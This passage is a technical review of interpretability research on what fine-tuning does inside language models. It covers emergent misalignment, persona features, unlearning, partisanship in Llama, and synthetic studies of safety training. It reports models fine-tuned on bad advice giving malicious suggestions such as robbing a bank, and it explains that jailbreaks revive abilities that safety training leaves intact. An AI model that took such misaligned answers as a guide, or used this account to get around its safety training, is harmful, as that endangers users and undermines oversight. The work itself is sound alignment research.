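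This procedure leaves out tokens that become less likely. The counting step takes only the largest increases, and the second method that Kocher and colleagues try, a matrix factorisation that groups tokens into topics, replaces every negative difference with zero. The increases may not reveal which token fell, even though probabilities must add up to 1 and something has to rise when a token falls. For example, if the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.1 and 0.09 each, the first token's log-probability falls by 2.2 and each of the others' rises by 2.2. A list of increases would contain the ten tokens, which may have nothing in common, and omit the one whose fall explains their rise.

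Counting the largest decreases would take only a change of sign in the code. However, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a negative $\Delta^v$ does not always mean a fall in probability. Comparing log-probabilities avoids this problem. The choice of text is a more serious difficulty. Kocher and colleagues found a hidden belief about colour words in Spanish replies only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. A fine-tuned model may likewise show no sign of a lost ability on random web pages, where the base model would seldom have used it. A fall also does not show which of the four states caused it. Output comparison is probably best as a first pass that takes little compute and helps researchers decide where to look inside the model.

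### Attribution within one model

All of these methods need two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, wanted to find the features behind a bad reply in a single model, and they chose a score that depends on cause and not just on change. They take a prompt to which the model sometimes replies badly. For each SAE direction $d_i$ they ask what would happen to a bad reply if the activation along that direction, at token $t$ of the prompt, had its average value. Running the model again for each of about two million features would cost too much, so they estimate the answer from the slope:

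$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the bad reply. A higher loss means the reply is less likely. A positive score means that replacing the activation with its average would make the bad reply less likely.

They describe the highest scores as belonging to features that are active and promote the reply. The formula also gives a positive score when a feature that opposes the reply is below its average, and this case matters more here. Suppose the gradient along a feature is 0.5, so that raising the feature would make the bad reply less likely, and the feature is 2 below its average. The score is $-(0.5)(-2) = +1$, the same as for an active feature that promotes the reply equally strongly.

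| Gradient | Deviation from average | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +2 | +1 | An active feature promotes the bad reply |
| 0.5 | −2 | +1 | A feature that would oppose the bad reply is unusually quiet |
| 0.5 | +2 | −1 | An active feature opposes the bad reply |
| −0.5 | −2 | −1 | A feature that would promote the bad reply is unusually quiet |

The second row is the kind of loss that matters for safety, because something that normally prevents a bad reply failed to do so. The score alone does not distinguish it from the first row, so a researcher has to record the two factors as well as their product. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measure the projection onto the direction rather than the SAE's own activation, which helps. An SAE activation cannot go below zero, and its average is often close to zero because most features are inactive on most texts, so it would have almost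 no room to fall below average.

To isolate the behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract each feature's score for a good reply from its score for a reply to the same prompt that shows the behaviour, then average over many pairs. They used 35 pairs from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they selected the top 100 features and steered with each one. Both lists contained more features that changed the behaviour than lists of the 100 largest activation differences between two models. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both and had the strongest effect when added to a model without the problem. These results suggest that a large change in activation is a mediocre guide to causal importance, and there is no obvious reason it should be a better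 guide for decreases.

But their steering test fits the first row of the table. They weaken each feature in the misaligned model to see whether bad replies become rarer, or strengthen it in an aligned model to see whether bad replies become more common. A protective feature with unusually low activation would fail both checks. The right test is to strengthen it in the misaligned model. A researcher who omits that test could discard a real loss as a false positive.

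If the average $\bar a$ comes from the fine-tuned model, the score can find a feature that is quiet on certain prompts but not one that fine-tuning silenced everywhere. Suppose a protective feature has a steady value of 6 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. Its deviation from the fine-tuned average is 0, so its score is 0. Using the base model's average instead, which is again an extension of OpenAI's method, makes the deviation −5, and with a gradient of 0.5 the score is +2.5. This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from 1 to 6, a wide range for a linear approximation, so someone would still need to test the feature directly by setting it to 6 and measuring how the reply changes.

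## Observations of real models: features that become quieter

Some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can quieten useful features comes from models that learned to give bad advice. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

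Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect doesn't depend on code. They generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and training on each dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

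Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If training on bad advice switches something off, it is therefore probably something broader than refusal. Refusal training may still offer some protection under reinforcement learning, where a small reasoning model without safety training became more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart.

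### Bad advice and the assistant persona

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They used it to compare the chat model's activations before and after the bad-advice training, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For steering, they shortlisted the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, then kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

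The strongest of these was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on prompts that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns many characters from its training text, and that training on bad advice amplifies the ones who would give it. In support, they found that adding the toxic persona direction to the original model lowered its loss on the bad-advice datasets, so raising this feature is one way for training to fit the data.

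Dupre la Tour (2025), in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features that had fallen most. The SAE and the prompts were the same. Dupre la Tour strengthened each feature in the misaligned models, at every token, by 0.4 times the median size of the residual stream activations. If the fall in a feature had contributed to the misalignment, strengthening it should bring back aligned answers. For several features it did. These are the ten that worked best:

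| Rank by size of fall | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instructional and consumer-oriented explanations |
| 66 | Sad news and remorse |
| 75 | Quotations in news and official announcements |
| 135 | Risk assessment and evidence-based recommendations |
| 249 | Legal, financial and regulatory documents |
| 278 | The start of an answer in question-and-answer text |
| 348 | The label that marks an answer in question-and-answer text |
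| 505 | Directive and strategic advice |
| 860 | Supportive advice from peers |
| 950 | Advice on lifestyle and self-improvement |

Seven of the ten features concern answers, explanations or advice, which OpenAI trained the original chat model to provide. The other three are harder to explain. Two of the ten came from the last 150 places on the list, so the cut-off at 1,000 probably left out others that would have worked. A search limited to the 100 largest falls would have found only three of the ten.

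The feature that fell most was also the most effective one to strengthen. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1 percent, whereas strengthening any of the other nine made answers less coherent. Dupre la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature for several reasons. It is the SAE's most active feature on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. It also fires weakly on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. Strengthening it produces advice that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, described as clear, neutral and practical.

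Among the rising features, the misaligned persona features caused misalignment when strengthened and reduced it when weakened. Many of the best falling features repaired misalignment when strengthened, but weakening them in the original model caused little misalignment. Dupre la Tour concludes that the misaligned personas cause bad behaviour while the assistant features protect against it.

A simpler explanation could account for part of this asymmetry: the features differ only in strength, and the original model is further from the threshold for misalignment than the fine-tuned one. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers when some score is above 0, and that the original model is at −5 and the fine-tuned one at +2. A feature that can move the score by 3 in either direction repairs the fine-tuned model (2 − 3 = −1) but doesn't break the original (−5 + 3 = −2). A feature that can move it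 by 6 does both. This explanation fits the weaker features better than the assistant persona, which repaired misalignment more than any other falling feature. When Dupre la Tour weakened it, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", a change of manner but not an obviously malicious one. Losing the assistant persona may therefore make misalignment easier without being enough to cause it. One could test this by weakening the assistant persona and strengthening the toxic persona together, each by an amount that has little effect alone.

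The strength of the steering limits what we can conclude from the repair. Adding 0.4 times the typical activation at every token may well add far more of the feature than fine-tuning removed. Steering that strong might make almost any model sound like a helpful assistant, whatever had made it misaligned. A closer test would restore the feature to its original value on each prompt and measure how much of the misalignment goes away. But Dupre la Tour tried 1,000 features at the same strength and only some worked, so the repair isn't a general effect of strong steering in any direction.

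Researchers could also reverse Wang and colleagues' test of training loss by weakening the assistant persona in the original model and measuring the model's loss on bad advice. If the loss falls, training probably suppresses the feature directly. If it doesn't, the feature may have weakened as a side effect of something else, such as the toxic persona becoming stronger.

### Quieter than which model?

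Dupre la Tour describes the comparison in two ways: as a change from before to after the bad-advice training, and, for the assistant persona, as a difference between misaligned models and "control models". These can give different answers. Suppose one copy of a chat model trains on bad advice and another on good advice about the same subject:

| Feature | Original | After good advice | After bad advice | Bad minus good | Bad minus original |
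|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

Distinguishing the changes in features A, B and C requires all three models. If we compare only the two fine-tuned copies, A and B both appear suppressed, although bad advice left B unchanged and good advice raised it. We also miss C, which both kinds of training silenced. If we compare only the bad-advice copy with the original, we find A and C, but we can't tell that C's fall had nothing to do with the advice being bad.

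Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared the two fine-tuned copies. They trained four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, on good and bad versions of medical, legal and security advice. Models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers in 17 to 35 percent of cases, and those trained on good advice did so in less than half a percent. The researchers then inspected the 200 features with the largest positive differences and the 200 with the largest negative ones.

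Most of these features tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens and had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the rest, the same groups recurred in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay were higher in the misaligned copies, and features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and assistant identity were lower. This agrees with the GPT-4o results and extends them to models and SAEs that other researchers can examine. However, because of the choice of comparison, some of the "suppressed" features may resemble feature B, since training on good medical advice could plausibly make a model more empathetic than it was before.

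Vetter and colleagues also report that only 7 to 27 percent of SAE features shifted at all under either kind of training. This percentage probably depends more on the prompts than on how much fine-tuning changes. They averaged over only 44 prompts, and most of the 131,000 or more features in each SAE would never fire on so little text. A feature that never fires in either model has a difference of exactly zero, while one that fires even once will almost always have some difference. The percentage would therefore probably rise with a larger and more varied set of prompts. A more useful finding is that a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total shift.

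Strengthening suppressed features repaired these models too:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

These figures are for the models trained on medical advice. The effect mostly carried over to the other subjects but was weakest for security. Only one of the three features is clearly about safety. The largest improvement came from the feature for polite hedging, which suggests that restoring an assistant's general manner may be enough, as a feature for explanatory text was in GPT-4o.

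The repairs would be more convincing with a control showing how often steering with a random feature reduces misalignment in a misaligned model. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 randomly chosen features per model, but that experiment tested how specific the harmful features were, and it found that random features almost never caused misalignment.

Some of their results also show that a fall in a feature isn't always the loss of something good. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for text that advocates lethal force caused misalignment in 12.5 percent of answers when they strengthened it in an aligned model. Yet in the security comparison, this feature was lower in the misaligned model than in the aligned one. Other features presumably more than made up for the fall.

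### When silence depends on the prompt

All of these experiments start from a finished chat model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead examines how political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B changed between the base model and the chat model. Meta made the Instruct version from the base model using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps the best of several sampled replies.

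Tam's measuring instrument is a linear probe at layer 18, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It defines a direction $\hat\omega$, and the partisan score of an activation $h$ is

$$s = h \cdot \hat\omega$$

with positive scores for text that resembles Republican tweets and negative scores for text that resembles Democratic ones. In the Instruct model the probe has an AUROC of 0.935, so partisan information is still easy to read after the chat training.

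Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday topics. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, a span of 1.753. The Instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter of that span. The text changed similarly. When completing a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model wrote in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the Instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Tam also identified five SAE features for partisan policy talk, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. These features fired occasionally in the base model but were at zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model.

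Tam concludes that the training left partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output, which would be the disconnected state. Some of the evidence supports a weaker conclusion.

The probe comes from layer 18 of the Instruct model, and the same direction may represent something else in the base model. Tam acknowledges this and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, although they seem to track the slant of its text. A probe trained on the base model would settle whether the scores mean the same thing in both models. The range is sensitive to a single prompt, because the Heritage Foundation sentence lies almost five standard deviations above the base model's mean. The standard deviation, which fell from 0.235 to 0.07, is a better measure of the compression.

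The compression could also be an artifact of how the activations were collected. Tam does not specify their token position or whether the Instruct model received its prompts in chat format. If the activations came from a formatting token at the end of each prompt, all 84 prompts would share that token and their scores would bunch together whatever the topic. The Instruct model used only 244 different SAE features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. Either a shared formatting token or a more uniform style from chat training could explain this difference.

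The SAE keeps the 64 strongest features for each input and sets all the others to zero. If the 64th strongest has an activation of 0.9, a policy feature at 0.8 appears as 0. Tam stresses that the policy features were at zero and not merely weakened, but in this SAE's output a weakened feature can look exactly like an absent one. Projecting the activations onto the feature directions, without the cut-off, would show whether the policy features were weakened or absent.

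Tam trained the SAE on activations from the same congressional tweets but does not name the model that produced them. It was probably the Instruct model, since the introduction describes earlier work that used SAEs on that model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam's companion paper, also uses the Instruct model and the same number of tweets. If so, the policy features can still activate in the Instruct model, because Tam labelled them by reading the tweets that activate them most. In that case, they stay silent on the 84 prompts because nothing in the prompts triggers them. If the SAE was instead trained on the base model, the features might be silent partly because they drifted to new directions.

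The two policy features for which Tam reports counts in the base model also fired rarely there. One fired on a single prompt. The other, which Tam links to social justice advocacy, fired on six, including prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. That is a small and rather noisy sample from which to infer that a model has stopped using political content.

One feature contributed most to the Instruct model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. It fires on tweets with numbered lists, citations and formal language, whatever their subject. Republicans happened to write more of those tweets, so the feature pushes the score slightly to the right. Its large contribution suggests a change of style. Chat training may have replaced advocacy with a formal list of views as the model's usual response to an unfinished political sentence, in which case the policy features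 would not fire.

The main argument for disconnection comes from steering. Tam added the directions of individual features to both models at the same strength. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them a joke, while the Instruct model still described their aims. The partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models, and Tam takes this as evidence that the internal representation still responds while the output does not. But the scores had to move equally, because

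$$(h + \alpha \hat d) \cdot \hat\omega = h \cdot \hat\omega + \alpha\, \hat d \cdot \hat\omega$$

and the last term doesn't depend on the model. Only the text provides evidence here. It does suggest that the Instruct model is less sensitive to these features, at least at the tested strengths. If its activations are larger than the base model's, as Minder and colleagues found for the chat version of Gemma 2, the same push is also relatively weaker.

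The later layers can still turn partisan signals into partisan output, however. Tam reports that in the companion study, strengthening the full partisan direction at layer 18 of the Instruct model produced partisan text, sometimes with the opposite slant to the one intended. Chat training probably made these features less likely to fire on ordinary prompts and reduced the effect of some of them, without removing the model's ability to write in a partisan voice.

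### Measuring losses across a whole model

When persona and policy features become less active, their labels make the change easy to interpret. Two studies measure changes across many features at once, so their results depend less on which features someone chose to examine but are harder to interpret.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used crosscoders to predict the side effects of unlearning. They made three chat models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, then compared each with its original on general text. As the models forgot more, the crosscoder's directions became shorter overall. Kassem and colleagues read this as a sign that features of the original model were "progressively suppressed or removed".

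The gradual change is useful evidence because it links the strength of the unlearning to the size of an internal effect. But a crosscoder without a length penalty can halve the length of a feature's direction in both models, double its activation, and reconstruct both models' activations just as well. The absolute lengths are therefore partly arbitrary, and the ratio between the two models is a safer measure. The phrase "suppressed or removed" also leaves unclear which of the two happened, and this distinction matters most for unlearning.

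MNEME, their full method, labels the changed features by subject and predicts which subjects the model will have become worse at. On the unlearned models, its predictions were right 92 to 98 percent of the time, against 47 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline if most subjects got worse. In a related test on a model with emergent misalignment, random guesses had a precision of 100 percent and an accuracy equal to their recall. That can happen only if every subject in the test got worse, so naming every subject would have scored perfectly. Knowing how many subjects did not get worse in the unlearning test would help in interpreting its result.

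Standard similarity measures can miss such changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool use. At the three layers examined, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.960. When Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE trained on the starting model, the similarity of the feature activations was as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the copy trained on inference. In that layer of the copy trained on refusal, the similarity was 0.980 for the original activations and 0.707 for the feature activations.

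Both numbers can be accurate, because raw activations can stay similar even when their content changes completely. Suppose every activation contains a component of length 5 that is the same on all texts, plus a feature of length 1 that carries the content. If fine-tuning replaces that feature with one at right angles to it, the raw similarity is 25/26, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant before it computes feature activations, which can remove the shared component. The feature activations before and after fine-tuning are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.

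The lower number can also overstate the change. Chopra's main analysis uses an SAE with 262,144 features, and a dictionary that large may contain near-duplicates. If a small shift moves an activation from one feature to a near-duplicate, the SAE shows a complete change although the meaning is almost the same. A feature just above its threshold can also drop to zero after a tiny change. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the fall comes from these effects.

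Neither similarity score measures how many features fine-tuning switched off, and neither does Chopra's count of "flipped" features. Chopra found the main directions along which activations changed, pushed the starting model's activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. Counting the two groups separately would not be enough, because the method does not determine which way training moved the activations along each direction. Chopra also subtracted the average change before the analysis. If training had lowered a feature by the same amount on every token, the subtraction would have removed that decrease.

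The counts also provide little support for Chopra's conclusion that refusal training acts unusually early in the network. Chopra reports 30 flipped features in an early layer and 10 in a late one for refusal training, while no other task had more in the early layer. But the analysis examined the top ten features for each direction it flagged, so these totals reflect three flagged directions in the early layer and one in the late layer, not the number of features that changed. Chopra already has the SAE's output for both models on the same texts, and could easily get a better measure by counting, for each feature, the tokens on which it went from active to inactive and, separately, those on which it went from inactive to active.

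### What a quiet feature leaves open

Even a perfect count of the features that become quieter would not show why their activations fell. After bad-advice training, the assistant persona feature in GPT-4o may be partly erased, suppressed by another part of the model, or simply not triggered at the start of a reply, and its average activation would fall in each case.

Steering can't distinguish between these explanations, because it supplies the missing signal from outside, as in Jang and colleagues' image classifier. When strengthening the assistant persona brings back aligned answers, this shows only that the later layers still respond to the persona, which is evidence against disconnection.

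Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.5 percent. Because the model recovered so quickly, and from data on a different subject, the first round of training probably did not erase the mechanisms that produce aligned answers. But the model may have recovered by weakening the toxic persona, whose activation did fall, so this result is only weak evidence about the assistant persona in particular.

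Researchers could run more specific tests, such as looking for text that still triggers the feature at its old strength, or for an inhibitor whose deletion restores it. Erasure is harder to establish, because failing to find either might only mean that the search was too narrow. To show that the mechanism is gone, researchers would have to know which weights produced the feature, and nobody knows that for a model like GPT-4o.

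## Controlled studies of what fine-tuning does to the weights

Researchers can get around this problem by building small models whose abilities they know in advance. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) compiled short programs directly into the weights of a transformer, so they knew which part of the network did what. They also trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. It learned five tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in the last 40 positions.

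They define a model as having a capability if a linear probe at some layer can read the right answer from the activations for every input that calls for it, regardless of how the model behaves. An ability that is disconnected or suppressed by an inhibitor therefore counts as present, while an untriggered ability counts as absent because the model computes nothing for the probe to read, even though the machinery is still in the weights.

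### Wrappers and revival

In the main experiment, a model that could count the letter "a" received further training to count "b". In some of the training sets, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could then get the right answer by counting "a" and adding 1. If $C(x)$ is the old count, the fine-tuned model computes

$$g(C(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. They hypothesize that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation like this on top of an old ability and leaves the ability in place.

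A wrapped ability can appear to be missing. For example, a model that counts the "a"s and adds 1 answers 8 for a string with seven "a"s and three "b"s, which is wrong for both letters. In one run, accuracy at counting "b" was 100 percent on strings where the fixed relation between the two counts held and 0 percent on other strings, while accuracy at counting "a" fell from 100 to 17.5 percent.

The same effect is easier to see in one of the compiled programs. Its first block sorts the letters of a string, and its last block returns the fifth largest. Jain and colleagues trained it to return the letter at a different rank. At the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step), training left the sorting intact and changed only the step that selects a letter. The model was then 91 percent accurate on the new task and 0.5 percent accurate on the old one, although most of the old program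 was still running. Higher learning rates distorted the sorting as well.

They used three tests to find out whether the ability to count "a" remained in the trained networks. The first was pruning, which means permanently deleting parts of the network. For each neuron with weights $\theta$, they computed $\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta L$, where $L$ is the loss on the old task. Deleting the neuron changes the loss by roughly

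$$\Delta L \approx -\,\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

so the neurons with the highest scores are the ones whose deletion should help the old task most. In models that had learned the add-one shortcut at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a" and made the new task worse. This search uses the correct answers to the old task, which makes it a mild form of training. Running it on a model that had never learned to count "a" would show how much of the recovery comes from the search itself. But deleting a handful of neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the ability was probably there.

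The second test was probing, and in most settings a linear probe could read the number of "a"s about as well after fine-tuning as before. The third was revival, or "reverse fine-tuning", which meant training the model on the old task again and measuring how quickly it recovered. The model recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included many examples of counting "b", and in about 3,000 steps when it had included very few. A control model that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

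The second recovery time is much less impressive than the first. The old ability revived fastest where the training had damaged it least. Where the loss was severe, the model needed two thirds as many steps as a control that had never had the ability. The real advantage was larger, because the control had a higher learning rate, but the result still looks more like partial damage than an intact ability under a thin wrapper.

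Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the ability directly, by training the model to answer with the number of "b"s when asked for the number of "a"s. The model still relearned the correct answers about as efficiently as it had after ordinary fine-tuning, and in most cases the probe could still recover the number of "a"s.

Another experiment imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The model had three tokens that all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards the model could not count "a" when the prompt contained that token, but it counted perfectly with either of the others, as long as "b" had been common enough in pretraining. A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the middle layers when the prompt contained the fine-tuned token. That token therefore still triggered the count, although the model's behaviour alone suggested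 that it didn't. The model was not using the result, so the ability was disconnected or suppressed.

### When the old ability did degrade

The wrapper account holds only under certain conditions. This table shows how accurately the models counted "a" after 10,000 steps of training to count "b", with no fixed relation between the two letters. All of them started at or near 100 percent.

| Share of pretraining counting tasks that used "b" | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
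|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.0% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 14.7% |

In the top row, the models could hardly count "b" before fine-tuning, so they had to develop a new ability, and the old one suffered. In the other rows, they could already count both letters and mostly kept both abilities. The exception is the bottom right cell, where accuracy was still 98.9 percent after 1,000 steps and fell only with longer training. It is unclear why the model in the row above stayed so much more accurate at the same learning rate, but the difference may just be variation between runs.

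Longer pretraining also protected the ability. Before fine-tuning, models pretrained for 50,000 and 200,000 steps could both count both letters almost perfectly. With "b" in 30 percent of the counting tasks and the middle learning rate, fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 73.7 percent in the model with 50,000 steps of pretraining, but only to 97.5 percent in the one with 200,000. By analogy, facts that a language model saw only a few times in pretraining may be easier to erase than skills it practised constantly, although the experiment doesn't test this.

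Two results suggest that fine-tuning sometimes damaged the mechanism, though low accuracy alone would not show this. In the first, the probe read the old count less accurately when "b" had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was above its lowest setting. The second, probably the study's clearest case of erasure, came from the compiled counting program, where the highest learning rate distorted the attention pattern that did the counting and gentle retraining could not restore it.

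### Stories without twists

To get closer to natural language, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters to write children's stories from instructions, which could ask for features such as a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. When they only left stories with twists out of the fine-tuning data, 44 or 69 percent of the models' stories still had one, depending on the learning rate. When they also attached the instruction for a twist to stories that had none, the share fell to 12 percent, the same as in a control model pretrained without any stories with twists.

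The control and the two models that had gone through the stronger method, at different learning rates, all started out writing twists 12 percent of the time, so the comparison is fair. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the control reached 31 percent and the other two reached 56 and 44 percent. But nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56 and 31 percent is only four stories, nine against five. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never got as low in the control.

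### Safety training and the null space

Counting tasks are a poor model of safety training because the prompt names the ability to use, whereas the harmfulness of a request usually depends on a combination of things. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, therefore built artificial data in which every input combines a task with an object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe, so neither the task nor the object alone determines whether a request is safe. In the artificial data, the tasks are fixed substitutions of one symbol for another, the objects are strings from a grammar, and a special "null" token stands for refusal.

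They taught small transformers to follow these instructions and then to refuse the unsafe ones, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning. They then compared the weights $W$ in the first layer of an MLP before safety training with the weights $W + \Delta W$ afterwards. Their main result is about the left null space of the weights, which contains the output directions orthogonal to every output $Wx$. Their summary, that safety training sends unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, can be misleading because that term usually means the set of inputs for which $Wx = 0$.

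A two-dimensional example shows the difference:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\, 0)$. It ignores the input $(1, -1)$, because the two numbers cancel, so that direction is its null space. Whatever the input, the second output is 0, so the second output axis is its left null space. Now suppose that $x_1$ is large when a request is recognisably unsafe:

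| Request | Input | Output before safety training | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Unsafe but disguised | (0.1, 2) | (2.1, 0) | (2.1, 0.3) |

Safety training has left the first output unchanged, so this layer still provides everything it used to. The training has also added a signal on a previously empty axis, and later layers can use this signal to trigger a refusal. The disguised request produces very little of this signal.

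In the trained networks the separation was only approximate. Jain and colleagues found that most of each main output direction of $\Delta W$ lay outside the space that $W$ writes to, but that would be true of almost any change. The first layer of an MLP in a network like this turns a list of $n$ numbers into one of $4n$, so $W$ can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions. A random direction would have about 87 percent of its length outside that space ($\sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87$). However, ordinary instruction training, which they used as a baseline, changed the weights in directions that overlapped much more with the space $W$ already wrote to, so safety training does seem to avoid it.

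They also found that $\Delta W$ had a large effect on unsafe inputs and an effect close to zero on safe ones. In the deeper layers, the activations for the two kinds of input formed separate clusters. They found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But they compared these chat models with the pretrained ones, so the differences include the effects of the rest of chat training as well as safety training.

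Jailbreaks provide the most direct evidence that the unsafe abilities remained. Different kinds of attack on one of the DPO models succeeded between 31.5 and 97.2 percent of the time. The attacks changed only the prompt, so the weights must still have encoded those abilities. $\Delta W$ responded about as weakly to successful attacks, such as the disguised request in the table, as it did to safe inputs. However, Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, which are the most likely to resemble safe inputs. Changing the strength of $\Delta W$'s response while keeping the prompt fixed would better test whether that response causes the refusal.

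They did change the strength of the whole update by running the model with weights $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 made the model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs, which supports the idea that $\Delta W$ carries the safety mechanism. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 brings back the unsafe behaviour, but only because it restores the old weights.

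Protecting the weights that safety training changed may not keep a model safe, even if the change is small and its location is known. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work that found sparse regions of the weights whose removal weakened alignment. Freezing those regions during later fine-tuning did not keep the models safe, plausibly because training can change other weights so that the safety signal no longer appears or no longer affects the output.

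### DPO and the toxic neurons

GPT-2 medium, whose toxic neurons kept almost the same weights after DPO, is a real language model, so nobody knew its abilities in advance. Lee and colleagues therefore first had to show that these neurons mattered. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons that write in a similar direction. Then they subtracted these directions from the last layer while the model was running, at a strength that reduced its fluency about as much as DPO did:

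| Change to the model | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Subtract the direction of one toxic neuron | 0.305 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 |

One direction was therefore enough to produce most of DPO's effect. Yet after DPO, every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

Small changes to the weights can silence a neuron because their effects add up along the residual stream. An MLP neuron writes $\sigma(x \cdot k)\, v$, where $x$ is the residual stream, $k$ determines when the neuron fires, $v$ is what it writes, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to roughly zero. Suppose $x \cdot k$ is 0.5 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning makes each of 12 earlier layers shift it by −0.05. The total shift is −0.6, so $x \cdot k$ becomes −0.1 and the neuron almost stops writing, although $k$ and $v$ are unchanged. Lee and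 colleagues could also reactivate the toxic neurons after DPO and make the model toxic again, so the later layers still responded to them.

The experiment shows that subtracting a single direction can make a model less toxic, but not that DPO works this way. In a later reply, Yang, Sondej and colleagues traced most of DPO's effect to small shifts across all the MLP neurons, which suggests that DPO mostly works differently.

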